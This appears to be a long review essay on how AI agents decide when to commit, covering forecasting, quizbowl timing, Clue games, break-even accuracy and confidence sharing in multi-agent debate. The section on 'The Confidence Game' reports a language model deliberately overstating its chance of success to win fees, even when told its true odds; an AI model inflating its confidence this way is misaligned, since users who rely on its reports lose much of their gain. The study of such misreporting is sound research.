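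Similarity between runs also can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones, because it compares runs with each other and not with the correct answer. The average similarity was 0.903 on the 62 questions that the model mostly got right and 0.932 on 21 that it mostly got wrong while repeating the same answer, a difference that was not statistically significant. If all ten searches return the same misleading page, the runs can agree as closely as ten runs that found a good page. Overlap in retrieved text had a correlation of −0.63 with variation in behaviour, and once Mehta and Datta accounted for this overlap, the internal states added nothing detectable. Ten runs of the log agent that all read the same "out of memory" errors would look as similar as ten runs that had found the full disk.

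Telling an agent to commit did not make it more accurate either. When Mehta and Datta added an instruction after step three to commit to a strategy, the number of steps varied 28% less than with neutral text of the same length, but accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 90.2% with the neutral text and 92.3% with no addition. Developers could still use the measure to give extra runs to unstable questions, since a monitor predicted from three partial runs whether the agent's behaviour on a question would be stable, with an AUROC of 0.81. They would still need to check separately that a stable answer is right before acting on it.

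### More data, more commitment, the same odds

Sometimes the right decision is not to commit. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested 12 frontier models on whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. Each model could answer with a probability, call a web search that returned nothing about the future, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted any answer as a commitment and varied how much market data came with the question.

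| Data shown with the question | Models' rate of commitment |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| Full panel of technical indicators | 54.0% |
| Full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The models were eight times as likely to answer with the full panel as with the bare question, but the average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% grew only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. Their answers with the full panel had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 from always saying 50%. There were only 40 cases and the models agreed on most of them, so the poor score may partly reflect how prices happened to move in that period.

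How bad this is depends on what counts as committing. Telling a client that a stock is "55% likely to rise" is close to the truth. When Aggarwal counted only answers at least 15 points away from 50%, the commitment rate with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 7.5%. The data made models much more likely to issue a forecast, but few of those forecasts were far from 50%. The harm would come from a system that turns any answer into a trade, because it would trade even when the agent rates the odds as nearly even.

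A technical panel might contain a weak but real signal, which would make answering less of a mistake. To test this, Aggarwal ran the models on 24 market events with true and false panels. Models committed on 24.5% of questions with a short baseline panel of prices, a seven-day change and two indicators, and on 37.6% with a full, accurate panel. They committed on 38.3% when Aggarwal replaced the six technical indicators with the same asset's values from an earlier date, and on 36.8% when he replaced every number on the panel.

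The similar rates show that the models did not need any real information about the asset to become more willing to answer. They do not show a failure to spot false data, because the false numbers were plausible and consistent with each other, so the models could not have noticed the substitution. The number of indicators mattered more than whether they were real. In a separate test on cryptocurrencies with seven models, the commitment rate was 0% with no indicators, 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven.

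The averages hide large differences between models. In the test with false panels, the three Claude models accounted for most of the effect:

| Model | Short panel | Full, accurate panel | Full panel, false indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.2% | 62.5% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| All 12 models | 24.5% | 37.6% | 38.3% |

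Two OpenAI models and Google's Gemma almost always answered, whatever the panel showed. Four models never answered, though one, Qwen3.7-plus, mostly gave replies that Aggarwal's software could not read. These rates can change with the questions. On another set about cryptocurrencies, sports and weather, Haiku committed on none of the unpredictable items and Opus on 86.1%.

The models could read the data. When the same kind of panel contained the answer to a question, such as whether an indicator was above a given value, they were right 99.9% of the time. They could also recognise unpredictable questions. When instructed to classify the question before acting, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel, and after doing so they answered only 4 times in 910. This instruction cut commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of the same length to be thorough cut it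 only to 47.6%.

Aggarwal also asked six open-weight models how much of a predictive edge they had. A simple threshold on that number separated answerable from unpredictable questions with 83.7% accuracy, while the models' own decisions about whether to answer were right 67.9% of the time. The lower figure counts a pointless web search as an error, and it rises to 73.9% when searches are left out. A developer could therefore get better decisions from these models by applying a threshold to their reported edge than by letting them choose.

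Training can teach models the missing restraint, within limits. Aggarwal fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. It then committed on none of the 40 share-price questions, at any level of data. But the trained models judged worse without room to reason. When the required format allowed only a decision and a probability, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78% across eleven trained versions. In that format, one version trained on slightly fewer cases committed on all 48 unpredictable cryptocurrency and weather questions it saw with full panels.

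Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested models in two stages with an option to abstain, and concluded that their confidence reports follow commitment more closely than correctness. In Aggarwal's experiment, commitment rose steeply while the stated probabilities hardly moved. The two results need not conflict, since confidence in a chosen answer is different from a forecast of a market. But neither result supports treating a stated confidence or probability as a plain estimate of accuracy that the agent then acts on.

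### Waiting after the answer is known

Agents can also commit too late. In *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (Ansell and Toney-Wails, 2026), six agents played the board game Clue, in which players work out which suspect, weapon and room are on three hidden cards. On each turn, a player suggests a combination, and another player who holds any of those cards must privately show one. A player who is sure of the answer can make a final accusation. Three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and three on Gemini 2.5 Flash, both small by current standards.

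In some games, a program kept a table for each agent of who could hold which card. Once only one suspect, weapon and room remained possible, the program added the solution and an explicit signal that the agent was ready to accuse. The prompt told the agents to treat the table as authoritative but did not order them to accuse when the signal appeared.

Agents often kept investigating after they received the signal to accuse. In six games where every agent had the table, 33 of the 36 players received the signal before the game ended. The accusation that ended the game came an average of 8.2 turns after the signal for Gemini players and 11.1 turns after it for GPT players. In six games where only two of the six players had the table, the averages were 15.3 turns for Gemini and 18.0 for GPT. A full round takes six turns, so these agents typically passed up at least one chance to accuse, and often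 two or three in the second set of games. The averages count turns until any player ended the game, so they only approximate each agent's own delay.

Waiting was risky because another player could win first. In the games where everyone had the table, the player who first suggested the true solution, with nobody able to disprove it, won only two out of six. The winning accusation came 7 to 19 turns after that suggestion. For the shop, the same delay would mean a longer outage after the log agent had confirmed the fault.

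Ansell and Toney-Wails interpret the delay as reluctance to take risks. But they did not report the agents' confidence, so the agents may instead have doubted the table or overlooked the signal. The sample is only 18 games, including six without a table. In those six, the agents eventually saw nearly all the cards, yet no player named the full solution, and their accusations had fewer than one of the three cards right on average. The same two models accused wrongly when they had to track the evidence themselves and late when a program tracked it for them. Telling them to "be more cautious" or "be more decisive" would have helped in one of these conditions and hurt in the other.

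### When the agent gains from sounding sure

So far, a high stated confidence might be an honest mistake. But an agent that benefits when others rely on it has a reason to overstate its odds even if it knows them exactly. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model this as a game between an agent and a user. The user can do a task herself at a cost $e$, which always succeeds, or pay the agent a smaller fee $c$ and risk failure. Success is worth $r$. Delegating pays if the agent's chance of success is above

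$$\rho^* = 1 - \frac{e - c}{r}$$

Suppose success is worth 10 to the user, doing the task herself costs her 4, and the agent's fee is 1. She should then delegate when the agent's chance of success is above 70%. The agent knows whether its chance on this task is high ($\rho^+$, above the threshold) or low ($\rho^-$, below it). It reports "high" or "low" and, if hired, keeps the fee even if it fails. If the user does not delegate, she does not learn whether the agent would have succeeded. Some agents always report honestly, others maximise their fees over two rounds, and the user does not know which kind she has.

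Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by the fee-maximising agents cannot be an equilibrium, a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour. If the user believed every report, she would attribute any failure after a "high" report to bad luck. The agent could then earn a fee by falsely reporting "high", without penalty, so it would start to do so and her trust would no longer be justified.

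How much it bluffs depends on how much it values future work. Let $\delta$ be the weight the agent puts on this round's fee and $1-\delta$ the weight on the next. A bluff on a hard task gains $\delta c$ now. If a single failure would end the user's trust, it also loses the next fee with probability $1-\rho^-$. Bluffing on every hard task therefore pays when

$$\delta > (1-\rho^-)(1-\delta)$$

In the experiments, the threshold was $\delta = 0.46$, which corresponds to a success rate of about 15% on hard tasks. A more patient agent still bluffs on some hard tasks, because if no agent bluffed, the user would go back to excusing failures. An agent whose reputation would survive a failure bluffs every time. In the theory, an agent may also understate its odds, but only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest.

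They then put a language model in the agent's role and told it the true chance that it would succeed, so ignorance could not explain a false report. Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and values of $\delta$, the model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It almost never understated its confidence, reporting "high" on 98.3% of the easy tasks. The model bluffed 72% of the time in cases where the theory predicts it always would.

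The agent's choices were mostly consistent with its own forecasts. When it was asked what each report would earn and its forecasts differed, it chose the report with the higher expected payoff 95% of the time. But it underestimated the user's willingness to accept a "high" report, expecting her to accept 68% of the time in situations where she always would. This explains much of its restraint.

Incentives may not explain all of the inflation. In 36 of the 100 combinations, the user would have refused whatever the agent reported, so bluffing could not earn anything. Yet the bluffing rate was at least 50% in 75 combinations, which must include at least 11 of those 36. The model may have misjudged the user there too, or it may tend to report high values regardless of payment. The set-up also created the incentive to bluff. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback could create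 a similar incentive, but they did not test that.

The effect remained when the model had to estimate its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions. When asked directly, it reported an average confidence of 82.2% but got 72.6% right, an overestimate of 9.6 points. In the game, the overestimate doubled to 19.2 points. The model's confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well in the game, averaging 13.9 points higher on right answers, compared with 28.5 points higher when the model answered directly. Among answers with a reported confidence of at least 90%, accuracy fell from 86.8% when the model answered directly to 74.0% in the game, although average reported confidence was almost the same.

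A user who knows that an agent exaggerates can discount its reports, but she still can't tell apart cases that the agent reports in the same way. Arghal and colleagues measured bluffing in the two-round game and calculated how much it hurt the user. A user who took the reports at face value lost 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed and responded in the best possible way still suffered 71% of that loss.

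## When is it worth committing early?

The 83% threshold for restarting the shop's server comes from comparing restarting with never restarting. But the log agent could also wait a few minutes for the other agents' findings and then decide. That option raises the confidence the agent needs to act now, by an amount that depends on how much the extra evidence would help and how much the agent would lose by being late. Games are useful for studying this tradeoff because their rules fix the gains and losses.

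### Interrupting a quiz question

Quizbowl is a team quiz in which a moderator reads out a question of several sentences, starting with obscure clues and ending with easy ones, and any player may interrupt to answer. Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Quizbowl*, treat this as a choice after every word between giving the current best guess and waiting for another word. In their records of online play, the average player interrupted after hearing 65% of the question and was right 60% of the time.

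A right answer earns 10 points. A wrong interruption costs 5 points, and the team can't try again. If the player is right with probability $p$, the expected gain from answering is

$$10p - 5(1-p) = 15p - 5$$

This is positive when $p$ is above one third, so a player who would otherwise stay silent for the whole question should answer whenever $p$ is above that threshold. QANTA's *Human Rules*, written for a 2026 competition in which people and AI systems play together, also give a figure of about one third.

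The figure leaves out the other team's points. After a wrong interruption, the opponents can wait for the easy final clue and collect 10 points. If they would have answered correctly anyway, they get those points whether you guess wrongly or say nothing, and the threshold for guessing falls to 20%. If neither team would have scored had you stayed silent, the threshold rises to 60%.

### What one more clue is worth

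Suppose that one more clue would raise your accuracy to 80%, and that there is a 70% chance that nobody else answers first. An answer at 80% is worth 15 × 0.8 − 5 = 7 points, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 points. Answering now is better only if $15p - 5$ is more than 4.9, which requires $p$ to be above 0.66. The threshold is about twice as high as it was without the option to wait. In general, if $s$ is the chance of still being able to answer and $p'$ the accuracy after the next clue, the threshold is

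$$p^* = \tfrac{1}{3} + s\,\bigl(p' - \tfrac{1}{3}\bigr)$$

This calculation ignores the points opponents gain when they answer first. Counting those points would not change much here. If opponents always get the questions that you don't, and you care about the difference in score, the threshold is 0.62.

Most of the 0.66 threshold comes from the value of waiting, not from the penalty. A comparison on QBWiki, a wiki about the game, lists a five-point loss for a wrong interruption under two common American rule sets and none under a third, PACE. According to PACE's *Game Format Summary*, a team that interrupts wrongly still loses its chance to answer. Without a penalty, waiting in the example above is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 points and answering now is worth $10p$, so the threshold only falls to 0.56.

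Rewards for speed have a larger effect. PACE awards 20 points instead of 10 for a right answer before a marked place in the question. If the next clue lies beyond that mark, the threshold for answering drops to 0.28. QANTA's *Computer Rules* also award up to five points on top of the usual ten for an early right answer.

Waiting is useful because the next clue may change what the agent does. A calibrated agent can't expect the clue to raise its confidence in its current answer, because if it could predict that increase, it should already be more confident.

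For example, suppose an agent is 50% sure, and the next clue is equally likely to raise this to 90% or cut it to 10%. Its expected confidence is still 50%. Answering now is worth 2.5 points on average. If the agent waits, it will answer at 90%, for an average of 8.5 points, and stay silent at 10%, so waiting is worth 4.25 points if nobody else can answer first. Waiting is better if the chance of still being able to answer is above 59%. An agent gains nothing by waiting if it would give the same answer whatever the clue was.

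In the shop, the agent can still restart the server if it waits, but the outage goes on. Suppose the metrics agent's graph will arrive in six minutes and raise the accuracy of the diagnosis to 95%. A correct restart then saves 0.9 hours instead of one, and a wrong one still loses five, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 5, or about 0.6 hours. Restarting now is worth $6p - 5$ hours, which exceeds 0.6 only if $p$ is above 93%. An agent that really was right 85% of the time would clear the original threshold of 83%, but it would gain only 0.1 hours by restarting at once, so it should wait for the graph.

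### Break-even accuracy

The same reasoning applies when an agent acts on many beliefs at once. In Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, a coordinator infers hidden facts about its teammates, such as which task a worker is suited to, and acts on them. They scale the score so that doing nothing counts as 0 and acting on entirely correct beliefs counts as 1. If a share $a$ of the beliefs is correct, and acting on a wrong belief is worth $\ell$ times as much as acting on a right one, the benefit of acting is

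$$B = a + (1-a)\,\ell$$

When $\ell$ is negative, acting on a wrong belief is worse than doing nothing. Setting $B$ to zero then gives the break-even accuracy:

$$a^* = \frac{|\ell|}{1+|\ell|}$$

If a wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good ($\ell = -1$), the coordinator must be right more than half the time. If it does three times as much harm ($\ell = -3$), it must be right more than three quarters of the time. For the earlier examples, the same formula gives a threshold of one third for Quizbowl ($\ell = -0.5$) and five sixths for the server ($\ell = -5$). When $\ell$ is zero or positive there is no threshold, because even a poor guess is at least as good as doing nothing.

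Beaumaster and Schrater note that, for a single belief, this is a known result from cost-sensitive learning. Their version for many beliefs assumes that the gains and losses can be added together. It also measures them against the coordinator doing nothing, so the threshold depends on how well the rest of the group works without the coordinator. In one test, they made the workers idle unless the coordinator gave them a task, and the threshold disappeared because the workers were doing nothing that a wrong order could disrupt.

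High accuracy alone doesn't justify acting. Beaumaster and Schrater give an example from records of people playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Players judged correctly whether a message was a lie 91.4% of the time, but a player who trusted every message would have been right 94.9% of the time. Acting on suspicion is worthwhile only if believing a lie does more than six times as much harm as a false accusation.

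### Thresholds measured in three games

Beaumaster and Schrater tested whether the threshold moves with the cost of a mistake. They gave coordinators beliefs with a controlled share of artificial errors and looked for the accuracy at which the score equalled that of doing nothing. They usually ran 2,000 games per setting. The runs used no language model.

The first game involves assigning tasks to twelve workers, each of whom follows one of ten hidden rules that determine which tasks suit them. Left alone, the workers choose tasks of a suitable type, which works fairly well but not perfectly. The coordinator may reassign one worker each round. Assigning a worker to the wrong type of task only wastes the round at the lowest penalty setting, but at the highest it removes the worker from the game for several rounds.

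In Level-Based Foraging, six agents collect food on a grid. Each agent has a strength level, and some food takes several agents to lift. The coordinator forms teams based on its estimates of the agents' levels. A team that is too weak fails and may receive a penalty, which the researchers varied from 0 to 1.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and help each other with hints. In this four-player version, each player also has a hidden convention. For some, a hint about colour means "play this card" and a hint about number means "keep it". For others it is the reverse. If a player gets a teammate's convention wrong, the teammate may play a bad card, which loses the group a life. If the group runs out of lives, it scores zero. Players who don't use any beliefs about conventions can still give hints that are safe under both, and the group then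 scores 11 to 13 points out of 25. It scores 18 to 20 when players know each other's conventions.

| Game | Lowest cost of a wrong action | Break-even accuracy | Highest cost of a wrong action | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task assignment | Wasted round | 0.655 | Worker out for several rounds | 0.779 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No penalty | 0.32 | Full penalty | 0.64 |
| Hanabi | Five lives | 0.621 | One life | 0.845 |

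The threshold rose with the cost in all three games, as Beaumaster and Schrater had predicted. In task assignment, the formula also matched the measured benefit closely at accuracies above 0.5. According to the formula, the thresholds in that game mean that a wrong assignment does between 1.9 and 3.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. The Hanabi figures are for independent errors. In that case, a coordinator that is right 70% of the time should act on its beliefs with five lives but not with one. When all players shared the same wrong beliefs, the thresholds were higher with two or more lives.

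The threshold also depends on which mistakes the agent makes. In Level-Based Foraging, a coordinator that underestimates an agent's level sends a larger team than necessary. The team still succeeds, so the penalty never applies. The threshold for these errors therefore stayed at 0.697 however high the penalty was. In task assignment, confusing two rules that suit the same type of task never triggered the extra harm, and the threshold for these errors stayed at 0.261 however large that harm was. For errors that put a worker on the wrong type of task, the threshold rose from 0.693 to 0.819 as the harm increased.

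This matters for real models, whose errors are not spread evenly. Beaumaster and Schrater had Claude Sonnet 5.5 infer the workers' rules after watching one round. It was right only 49.6% of the time, which is below every threshold for task assignment in the table. Acting on its answers still beat doing nothing in all three cost settings they tried, by 0.32, 0.27 and 0.22 on the scale where full knowledge scores 1. Only 1% of its errors involved the wrong type of task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right only 33.0% of the time, and 9% of its errors involved the wrong type of task. Acting on its answers scored 0.18 at the lowest cost and −0.13 at the highest, though the negative score was not clearly different from zero.

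A developer can estimate the threshold without testing every level of accuracy. Beaumaster and Schrater replayed games with a fully informed coordinator, inserted a few wrong beliefs and measured the damage. Their estimates were within 0.03 of the measured threshold in every task assignment case, and within 0.05 in 30 of 31 Level-Based Foraging cases. The method requires a simulator in which the developer can set the agent's beliefs. The shop has no such simulator, but it could estimate the damage from a wrong restart using past incidents.

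They also tested early commitment in Hanabi, using a statistical program that inferred each player's convention from their play. After one round, a group that acted on all the program's guesses scored between 0.18 and 0.74 below a cautious group that used none of them. When players withheld risky hints from teammates whose conventions the program had not yet identified, they scored 0.30 above the cautious group. So after one round, it was better to commit on some teammates and wait on the others.

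### Crossing a correct threshold too soon

A correct threshold doesn't help an agent that overestimates its accuracy. In quizbowl, for example, an agent's actual accuracy might be 25% after the first clue, 45% after the second and 80% after the third, while the agent states 50%, 70% and 95%. After each clue, the agent has a 70% chance of still being able to answer after the next one.

| Clues heard | Actual accuracy | Stated confidence | Threshold | Points from answering | Points from waiting |
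|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.56 | −1.25 | 3.43 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 1.75 | 4.90 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 7.00 | none |

The thresholds are correct because they follow from the actual accuracies. A calibrated agent would wait for the third clue. The overconfident agent waits after the first clue but answers after the second, when its stated confidence of 70% exceeds the 66% threshold. It gains 1.75 points on average instead of 4.90.

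If the agent worked out the threshold itself, its overconfidence could partly cancel out. It would expect to be 95% accurate after the third clue, so it would set the threshold after the second clue at about 77% and wait. Overconfidence leads to early answers when it inflates the agent's confidence in its current guess more than the accuracy it expects to have later, or when a developer has fixed the threshold in advance.

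When a wrong restart wastes more time, the same overconfidence causes a net loss rather than just a smaller gain. When the log agent states 85% confidence, it is right only one time in four, and each restart at that level loses the shop 3.5 hours on average.

### Requiring 90% when one third breaks even

One way to deal with an overconfident agent is to demand a higher stated confidence than the scoring implies. Das and Provath (2026), in *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning*, did this in their entry for the QANTA 2026 competition. Their quizbowl agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. The competition gave 1 point for a right answer and took away 0.5 for a wrong one, so they wrote the expected value of answering as

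$$\mathrm{EV} = P(\text{correct}) - 0.5 \times P(\text{incorrect})$$

This is the ordinary quizbowl ratio and breaks even at one third. But their agent answered only when it stated a confidence of at least 90%. They chose this level after comparing three thresholds on a small set of practice questions:

| Required confidence | Average score | Answers that were right | Average position of the answer |
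|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | −0.2 | 25% | 25 |
| 85% | 0.0 | 75% | 39 |
| 90% | +0.5 | 100% | 48 |

At the lowest of these thresholds, the agent reported at least 75% confidence but was right only a quarter of the time, which is below break-even. Das and Provath also found that the agent often revised guesses made at 80 to 85% confidence as more clues came in. It would identify the right novel but name its narrator, Nick Carraway, instead of Jay Gatsby, or confuse Frodo with Bilbo. Another clue is especially useful in such cases because it can separate two candidates that both fit so far. The 90% requirement therefore made up for overconfidence and allowed for the value of waiting, although Das and Provath did not estimate the two separately.

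The practice results are weak evidence for the exact figure. All three shares of right answers are multiples of 25%, which suggests very few questions. In the official evaluation, the agent answered 94.2% of the questions and was right on 72.5% of those, not 100%. If it kept to its rule, it stated at least 90% confidence in each answer, so its confidence was still at least 17.5 points too high on average.

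Whether to lower the requirement depends on how accurate the extra answers would be and on what the agent would have gained by waiting instead. The 72.5% accuracy is an average over all the agent's answers, so it doesn't by itself show that the agent was too cautious, even though it is far above one third.

The agent also lost points by answering too late. It would have earned about 0.55 points per question if every answer had counted, but its official score was 0.238. QANTA's *Human-AI Cooperative QA Leaderboard* simulates each question against records of human play and counts an answer only if it comes before the human's. The entry ranked first overall with 0.402, a total that includes a second type of question without interruptions. On the interruptible questions alone, another agent scored slightly higher, at 0.246, so the results don't show that 90% was the best choice.

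Das and Provath also tried to correct one common error in the confidence itself. On science questions, the agent's confidence often became very high after a single number or measurement. They instructed the agent not to raise its confidence on such evidence unless a name, the context of a formula or several independent clues supported the same answer. They report that this reduced wrong interruptions on science questions, but give no figures.

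### Models' timing compared with people's

People also have to decide when to answer, and experienced quizbowl players practise this for years. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) compared their timing with that of language models in early 2025. The comparison used 93 live matches involving 17 human teams, GPT-4, GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral-7b-Instruct. In 55 of them, a human team played against a model.

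The 243 questions were deliberately hard for models. While writing, the authors of the questions could see the guesses of an older model, GPT-3.5, and revised the clues so that it would fail until at least the second-to-last sentence. GPT-4o's accuracy rose slowly as a result. Applying the quizbowl score to it gives the expected points for answering every question at a given stage:

| Share of clues revealed | GPT-4o's accuracy | Expected points from answering |
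|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.6% | −3.7 |
| 40% | 22.7% | −1.6 |
| 60% | 32.1% | −0.2 |
| 80% | 42.9% | 1.4 |
| 100% | 53.8% | 3.1 |

The right time to commit depends on the questions as well as the scoring. Without a way to tell easy questions from hard ones, GPT-4o should have waited until more than 60% of the clues were out before answering. At 80% of the clues, waiting for the rest would have been better than answering if it had at least a 47% chance of still being able to answer at the end. On an earlier set of questions that was easier for models, GPT-4 was 80% accurate after 60% of the clues, so answering then would have been worth 7 points on average.

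In the matches, GPT-4 and GPT-4o interrupted with wrong answers substantially more often than the human teams, and all three models were overconfident early in the questions. Players called GPT-4 "too aggressive". For instance, one question described Alice Walker's trip to Eatonville to write about the author Zora Neale Hurston. GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston", while human players correctly said "Alice Walker".

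Most human teams had a better balance of right and wrong interruptions than GPT-4 and GPT-4o, even though the models were more accurate than the lower three quarters of human players for most of each question. Lack of knowledge therefore does not explain the difference. In a separate survey, 15 players gave a guess after every clue and said whether they would interrupt. When their guess was right, they chose to interrupt more than half the time on most questions. The models did so less than 45% of the time, and they were typically more likely than people to interrupt when their guess was wrong.

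The models were thus too hesitant with right answers and too quick with wrong ones. Changing the threshold can't fix both problems, because raising it would prevent some wrong interruptions but hold back more right answers, and lowering it would do the reverse. The models needed to get better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. People also improved at this during a question, becoming more likely to interrupt when they were right as more clues came out, while the models got worse, becoming less likely to interrupt when they were right.

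Some of the models' bad timing may be due to how Sung and colleagues determined when the models would interrupt. They used a threshold on the probabilities a model gave to the words of its answer. They had tuned this threshold on older questions that were not designed to mislead models, choosing the value that gave the best chance of answering correctly before the average human player. That target leaves out the five-point penalty for a wrong answer, so it favours interrupting earlier than the match rules justify.

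The comparison with people also depends on the model and the measure. In every subject category, GPT-4o had a slightly better ratio of right to wrong interruptions than the human players, and GPT-4 had a worse one. These players were experienced, so the results are little evidence of how well an average person would time an answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a later tournament with mixed teams of people and AI agents. The agents, which used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were wrong in 29.4% of their interruptions, compared with 20.0% for people.

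## What is one agent's stated confidence worth to the others?

A quizbowl agent that decides whether to interrupt needs only its own confidence. In a group, the other agents may also use that number to decide whose diagnosis to follow, who speaks next or how much each vote counts. When the log agent reports "memory leak, 85%", the change agent has to judge how far to trust the 85% without having read the error messages. In studies of debates, question sets and coding tasks, how reliable stated confidence is varies widely between models. Some groups did worse by following their most confident member than by picking a member at random.

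### Confidence rises during a debate

An agent that learns from the other side's arguments should become more confident in some debates and less confident in others. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested this in 60 policy debates among ten models from 2024 and 2025. Each debate had three rounds of speeches: opening, rebuttal and closing. In each round, the two models could read all speeches from earlier rounds but not each other's current one. After every speech, each model privately stated its chance of winning.

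The debaters' average stated confidence that they would win was 72.9% after the opening, 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% after the closing speech. Only one side can win a debate, so the average over both sides should be 50%, however unequal the debaters are. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final stated confidence was above 75%.

Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility, which is slightly too strong for a single debate. Each model had read its own closing speech but not its opponent's, and two well-calibrated debaters with different information can both expect to win. But the 83.3% figure is an average across debates, and well-calibrated debaters can't both expect to win on average.

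Further debates between copies of the same model ruled out differences in skill:

| Debate | After the opening | After the closing |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies that see each other's stated chances | 63.5% | 74.2% |
| Copies told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

Seeing an opponent's equally high stated confidence made almost no difference. Prompting agents to explicitly consider why the opponent could win worked better, limiting the rise in confidence to about 3 points.

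If the log agent goes from 85% to 95% during a discussion, the rise alone is therefore weak evidence for a memory leak. It is unclear how large the effect would be in the shop, because these debaters had to defend an assigned side and predict a verdict, while the shop's agents are looking for a cause together. Cooperative discussion has a related problem, however. In the maths groups that Jiang and colleagues studied, answers from later rounds were less likely to be right than earlier answers with the same stated confidence, probably because the problems still under discussion in later rounds were harder.

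### When sharing confidence helps

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to share confidence anyway. It builds on a model by Choi and colleagues in which all agents are identical. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total count. After each round, it adds one to an answer's count for each agent that gave it.

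Suppose five agents each have a 60% chance of giving the right answer. On average they give three right answers and two wrong ones, so 60% of the new counts are right and the belief stays where it was. If $p_t$ is an agent's belief in the right answer after round $t$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t \mid \text{debate so far}] = p_{t-1}$$

Debate of this kind neither helps nor hurts on average. If the agents instead weight each answer by its stated confidence, and right answers carry a weight of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.6, the new counts are 2.4 to 1.2, or 67% right, and the belief moves towards the right answer. With the two weights swapped, only 53% of the new counts are right, and the debate makes the group worse. The benefit therefore depends on discrimination, meaning that more confident answers are more likely to be right. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected belief in the right answer rises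 with confidence weighting when this condition holds.

To get closer to that condition, they trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to state calibrated confidence and to use the confidence of others. Groups of five copies debated for five rounds. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, ordinary debate was worse than a simple vote, and debate with confidence was slightly better than both:

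| Method | Qwen, MMLU | Llama, MMLU | Qwen, GPQA | Llama, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate without confidence | 72.7% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.4% | 71.1% | 33.5% | 29.0% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 76.9% | 72.0% | 35.0% | 35.2% |

The models had not trained on GPQA's science questions, so those gains are not just familiarity with the test. But some of the improvement may come from the training rather than the confidence. Zhu and colleagues also trained a version only to choose the best answer. When both versions started from a more varied set of answers, the one with confidence was only 0.1 to 2.2 points more accurate on the two benchmarks outside the training data.

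A method that leaves the models unchanged produced larger gains. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. The models answered alone, then debated for two rounds. In the debate, each answer appeared with a confidence score, and the models were told to pay special attention to it. Some runs first corrected the scores using a logistic curve fitted to other questions. The table shows the accuracy of the pair with Llama.

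| Benchmark | No confidence | Raw stated confidence | Corrected stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIGGSM (arithmetic) | 62.1% | 60.8% | 65.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 73.0% | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| MMLU | 78.3% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 69.3% | 73.0% | 72.5% |

This comparison slightly overstates the value of sharing confidence during the debate, because when the agents still disagreed at the end, the system with confidence took the more confident agent's answer, while the one without it picked at random. But the agents' own final answers also improved. Llama's accuracy on MMLU was 76.7% after a debate without confidence and 83.1% after one with corrected confidence, so the confidence scores also helped it decide when to change its answer.

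Sharing confidence did not make up for a weak partner. On the arithmetic problems, Phi-4 alone was right 76.0% of the time, and every debate between Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini scored lower.

Lin and Hooi suggest that an agent's confidence helps the others only if it reflects what the agent knows about the question and is on a scale comparable with other models' scores. Their evidence comes from MMLU debates between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4, with confidence calculated from token probabilities. They looked at cases where one agent was right, the other was wrong and their scores differed. Before any discussion, the right agent had the higher score in 67% of these cases with corrected scores and 61% with raw scores. After one round of discussion, it did so in 57% with corrected scores but only 27% with raw scores, so the higher raw score usually belonged to the wrong agent. Final accuracy was 83.5% with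 corrected scores and 80.1% with raw scores.

The gains did not carry over when Elahi and colleagues ran the same method with pairs of smaller open-weight models on five benchmarks. The pairs scored 4.4 points higher on MMLU than the better model of each pair working alone, but 2.8 to 7.3 points lower on the other four benchmarks, which covered yes-or-no reading questions, the stance of a text (two benchmarks) and hate speech. All scores are F1, a measure of classification performance. Debate without confidence scored within one point of the same method on every benchmark, so sharing confidence neither caused nor prevented the losses.

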